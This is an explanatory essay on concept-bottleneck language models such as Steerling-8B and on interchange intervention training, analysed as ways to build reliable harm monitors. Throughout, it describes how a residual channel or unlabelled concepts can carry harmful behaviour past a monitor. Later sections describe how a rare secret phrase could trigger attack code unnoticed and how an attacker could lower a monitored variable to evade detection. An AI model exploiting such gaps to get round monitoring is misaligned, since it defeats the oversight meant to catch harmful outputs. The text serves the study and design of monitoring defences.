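A list of concepts is unlikely to contain everything a language model needs to write a sentence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its bottleneck can make it much worse at its task. Designers therefore often add a bypass that carries other information directly to the output.

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has a bypass of this kind. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* claims that the architecture "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), supports a weaker claim. After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the activation $h$ into three parts and adds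 them up again:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar{h} = h$, so when the model runs normally, the output layer receives the same activation as it would without the module. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of a labelled, an unlabelled and a residual part. However, such an exact sum exists for any choice of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, including random vectors, so it is not evidence that the labelled concepts matter.

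Training pushes information into the concepts by randomly dropping the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so the model must sometimes predict without it. The paper measures success by concept contribution, the share of the three parts' combined size that comes from $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$. Steerling-8B reached 0.876, but this score includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts that a person has named.

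A residual of one eighth can also decide what the model does. Suppose a dangerous request produces these scores for two possible first words of the reply:

| First word | Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 4 | 3 | $-1$ | 6 |
| "Sure" | 4 | 3 | $+1$ | 8 |

The concept contribution is $7/8 = 0.875$ for both words, almost exactly Steerling's average. But the concepts don't make either word more likely than the other, and the residual alone makes "Sure" about seven times as likely as "Sorry".

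Another part of the training discourages the unlabelled concepts $\hat{u}$, and later the residual $\varepsilon$, from duplicating the labelled concepts. It penalises only covariance, so either could encode harm nonlinearly, as the four clusters do, without any penalty. COCA's proof has the same gap. Even the linear separation weakened late in pretraining, when the penalty rose sharply, though further training reduced the penalty by 19%.

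The developers tried removing the residual from a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Concept contribution then became 1 by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Random guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. The developers kept the residual, and removing it would still have left the unlabelled concepts as a bypass.

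### Changing Steerling's concepts

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* criticises probes because they can detect information without confirming that the model uses it. Steerling's concepts should be held to the same standard, by changing them and watching the output. Changing a concept score changes $\bar{h}$ if the residual stays at its old value, but the change cancels out if the model recalculates the residual from the edited score.

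*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that editing concepts reduced the rate of harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. The edits suppressed harmful concepts and copied in the concept pattern of a refusal, "I cannot help with that". This suggests that large edits to the concepts can control the output. It is weaker evidence about what caused the harmful answers, since copying in the pattern of a refusal could produce a refusal whatever the cause. The evaluation used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the edits would spoil harmless answers. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

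The technical paper describes an attempt to make a pretrained model write about chosen concepts by adding the concepts' directions to its activations. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. The model had never encountered such changes in training. After the researchers trained it to respond to them, the average rating for how clearly the text expressed the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Building a concept into the architecture was evidently not enough to make the model respond to it reliably.

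Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran an outside test. They asked Steerling-8B to spot medical emergencies in patient descriptions, then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. Their best result with fixed settings came, oddly, from setting those concepts to zero:

| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected, of 85 | Correct detections lost, of 47 |
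|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related | 17 | 25 |
| Random | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant, so the hazard concepts gave no special control over the answer. But Steerling could barely detect hazards to begin with. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so there was little detection for the concepts to control.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concepts contributing almost nothing, citing the 99.92% of concept activations that were below 0.01. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final model builds each prediction from its top 32 labelled concepts. If only those were active, 99.9% of the 33,732 would be inactive however much the 32 contributed. The test casts doubt on the claim that Steerling's named concepts control its decisions, but it doesn't settle whether they do so on tasks the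 model can perform.

### Interchange intervention training

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with its value from another input, as in the addition network with two idle units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method:

1. Write a causal model, a small program that specifies how the output should depend on a chosen variable.
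2. Choose the part of the network that will hold the variable.
3. Run the network on a source input and save the value of that part.
4. Run it on a base input, replace the value with the saved one, and let the network finish.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model, and use its output as the correct answer.
6. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to that answer.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

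$$u_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and outputs "true" when $u_1 + u_2 > 1$. It is right on all four possible inputs. In the causal model, $u_1$ should stand for $x_1$ and $u_2$ for $x_2$.

With $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 0)$ as the source, swapping $u_1$ gives the causal model a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so the answer should be "true". In the network, $u_1$ becomes 0.45 and $u_2$ stays at 0.5. The sum is 0.95, and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, although the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. A single training update fixes all six.

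The update doesn't remove the extra information from the units. When $x_1$ is 1, $u_1$ is about 0.50 if $x_2$ is 0 and 0.55 if $x_2$ is 1, so $u_1$ still carries a second bit, like the scores of 0.91 and 0.97. Before training, a difference of this size could change the answer. With $u_2$ at 0.55, the network output "true" when $u_1$ was 0.50 and "false" when it was 0.45. After training, such a difference doesn't change the answer in any swap. The network has been trained not to use the extra information, whereas a bottleneck tries to keep that information from reaching the output.

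Geiger and colleagues then tested larger networks on three tasks. In one, a handwritten digit in the corner of an image determines which of three other digits the network should read. They compared interchange intervention training with multi-task training, which is very close to the reverse proposal because it adjusts the network so that a classifier can predict the causal variables from its activations. Interchange intervention training gave the best results in all their experiments, and its networks followed the causal model more closely. Making a variable readable was therefore less effective than training on its use directly at making a network use it.

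Others have used the method on different problems. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) uses it to teach language models about the letters in their tokens, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to models that predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. The library *pyvene* (2024) includes an example that trains on swaps in GPT-2's residual stream, which a harm monitor might also read.

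### What the swaps secure

Swaps are useful for monitoring because they can create activations that no ordinary input produces. In the earlier two-coordinate model, the monitor reads coordinate 1 and the model acts on coordinate 2. Copying coordinate 1 from a harmful request into a harmless one produces $(1,0)$. The model's output doesn't change, so the loss is high, and training pushes the model to rely on coordinate 1.

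Successful training also gives evidence against a second route. If replacing the monitored variable with its value from a harmless request stops the model from writing an attack it would otherwise write, then nothing else in that run was enough to produce the attack.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network implements the causal model, meaning that corresponding swaps have the same effect in both. Developers can't check every pair for a language model, because even a million prompts give a trillion ordered pairs, so they have to sample. Suppose a secret phrase makes the model write attack code regardless of the monitored variable's value, and the phrase appears in one prompt in a million. With 10,000 random swaps, the chance that any base prompt contains the phrase is about 1%, but an attacker who knows the phrase will use it every time.

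The developer's choice of causal model also affects safety. Suppose the model must refuse when the variable reads "harmful" and help otherwise. If the developer takes the variable's value from a cake recipe request and swaps it into a request for bomb instructions, the correct answer under this rule is to give the instructions. Training would therefore teach the model to help whenever an attacker lowered the variable, which would also keep the monitor from flagging the request. A better rule requires the variable to read "harmful" before the model can write anything harmful. The correct answer to the same swap is then a harmless reply, so an attacker who lowers the variable to evade the monitor also stops the model from writing the instructions.

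Later training can weaken a dependence that earlier training created. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through the training of two small language models. They measured how well a probe could read each concept and how sensitive the model's loss was to changes along the concept's directions. Probe performance usually kept rising. For some concepts, such as parts of speech, the sensitivity peaked early and then fell, though it stayed above that of a control. A probe might not reveal such a change, so a developer would need to repeat the swaps after every later stage of training.

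### Guarantees and costs

The methods differ in which of the three conditions they can meet. Coverage means that the monitor fires whenever the harmful behaviour occurs. Sufficiency means that, once the monitored variable is known, nothing else in the activation helps to predict the behaviour. The causal condition means that changing anything other than the monitored variable never switches the behaviour on or off.

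| Method | Coverage | Sufficiency | Causal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with rounded scores and no bypass | Only if the monitor recognises every harmful combination of scores | Met if the monitor reads all the scores | Met if the monitor reads all the scores |
| Bottleneck with exact scores, which the monitor rounds | Not guaranteed | Can fail through leakage | Can fail through leakage |
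| Bottleneck with a residual channel | Not guaranteed | Can fail through the residual | Can fail through the residual |
| Interchange intervention training | Supported on inputs like those tested | Supported on inputs like those tested | Met for the swaps that succeed |

Only the strictest bottleneck meets any of the conditions by design, and it is the hardest to build into a capable language model. Removing Steerling's residual hurt performance even though the model kept its exact scores and more than 100,000 unlabelled concepts.

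Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. In smaller matched experiments, adding the module only slightly changed how performance scaled with computing power. Performance is easier to preserve when the output layer can still receive the whole activation.

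Labeling the data also takes a lot of resources. Guide Labs built an automatic system to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens of text with its concepts. Most of the labels apply to a passage rather than to particular tokens, so the company needed another 400 million tokens with finer labels to train the model to respond to changes.

Interchange intervention training can work with labels for a single variable, such as harm, but each swap requires the model to process two inputs. The training also needs a correct answer for every swap, which is simple to provide when the answer is "true" or "false" and much harder when it is a page of text. In Geiger and colleagues' experiments, the language model was BERT, which labeled the relation between two sentences. A harm monitor would need the output of a far larger model that writes freely to depend on the monitored variable, even on prompts that an attacker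 has designed to bypass that variable.
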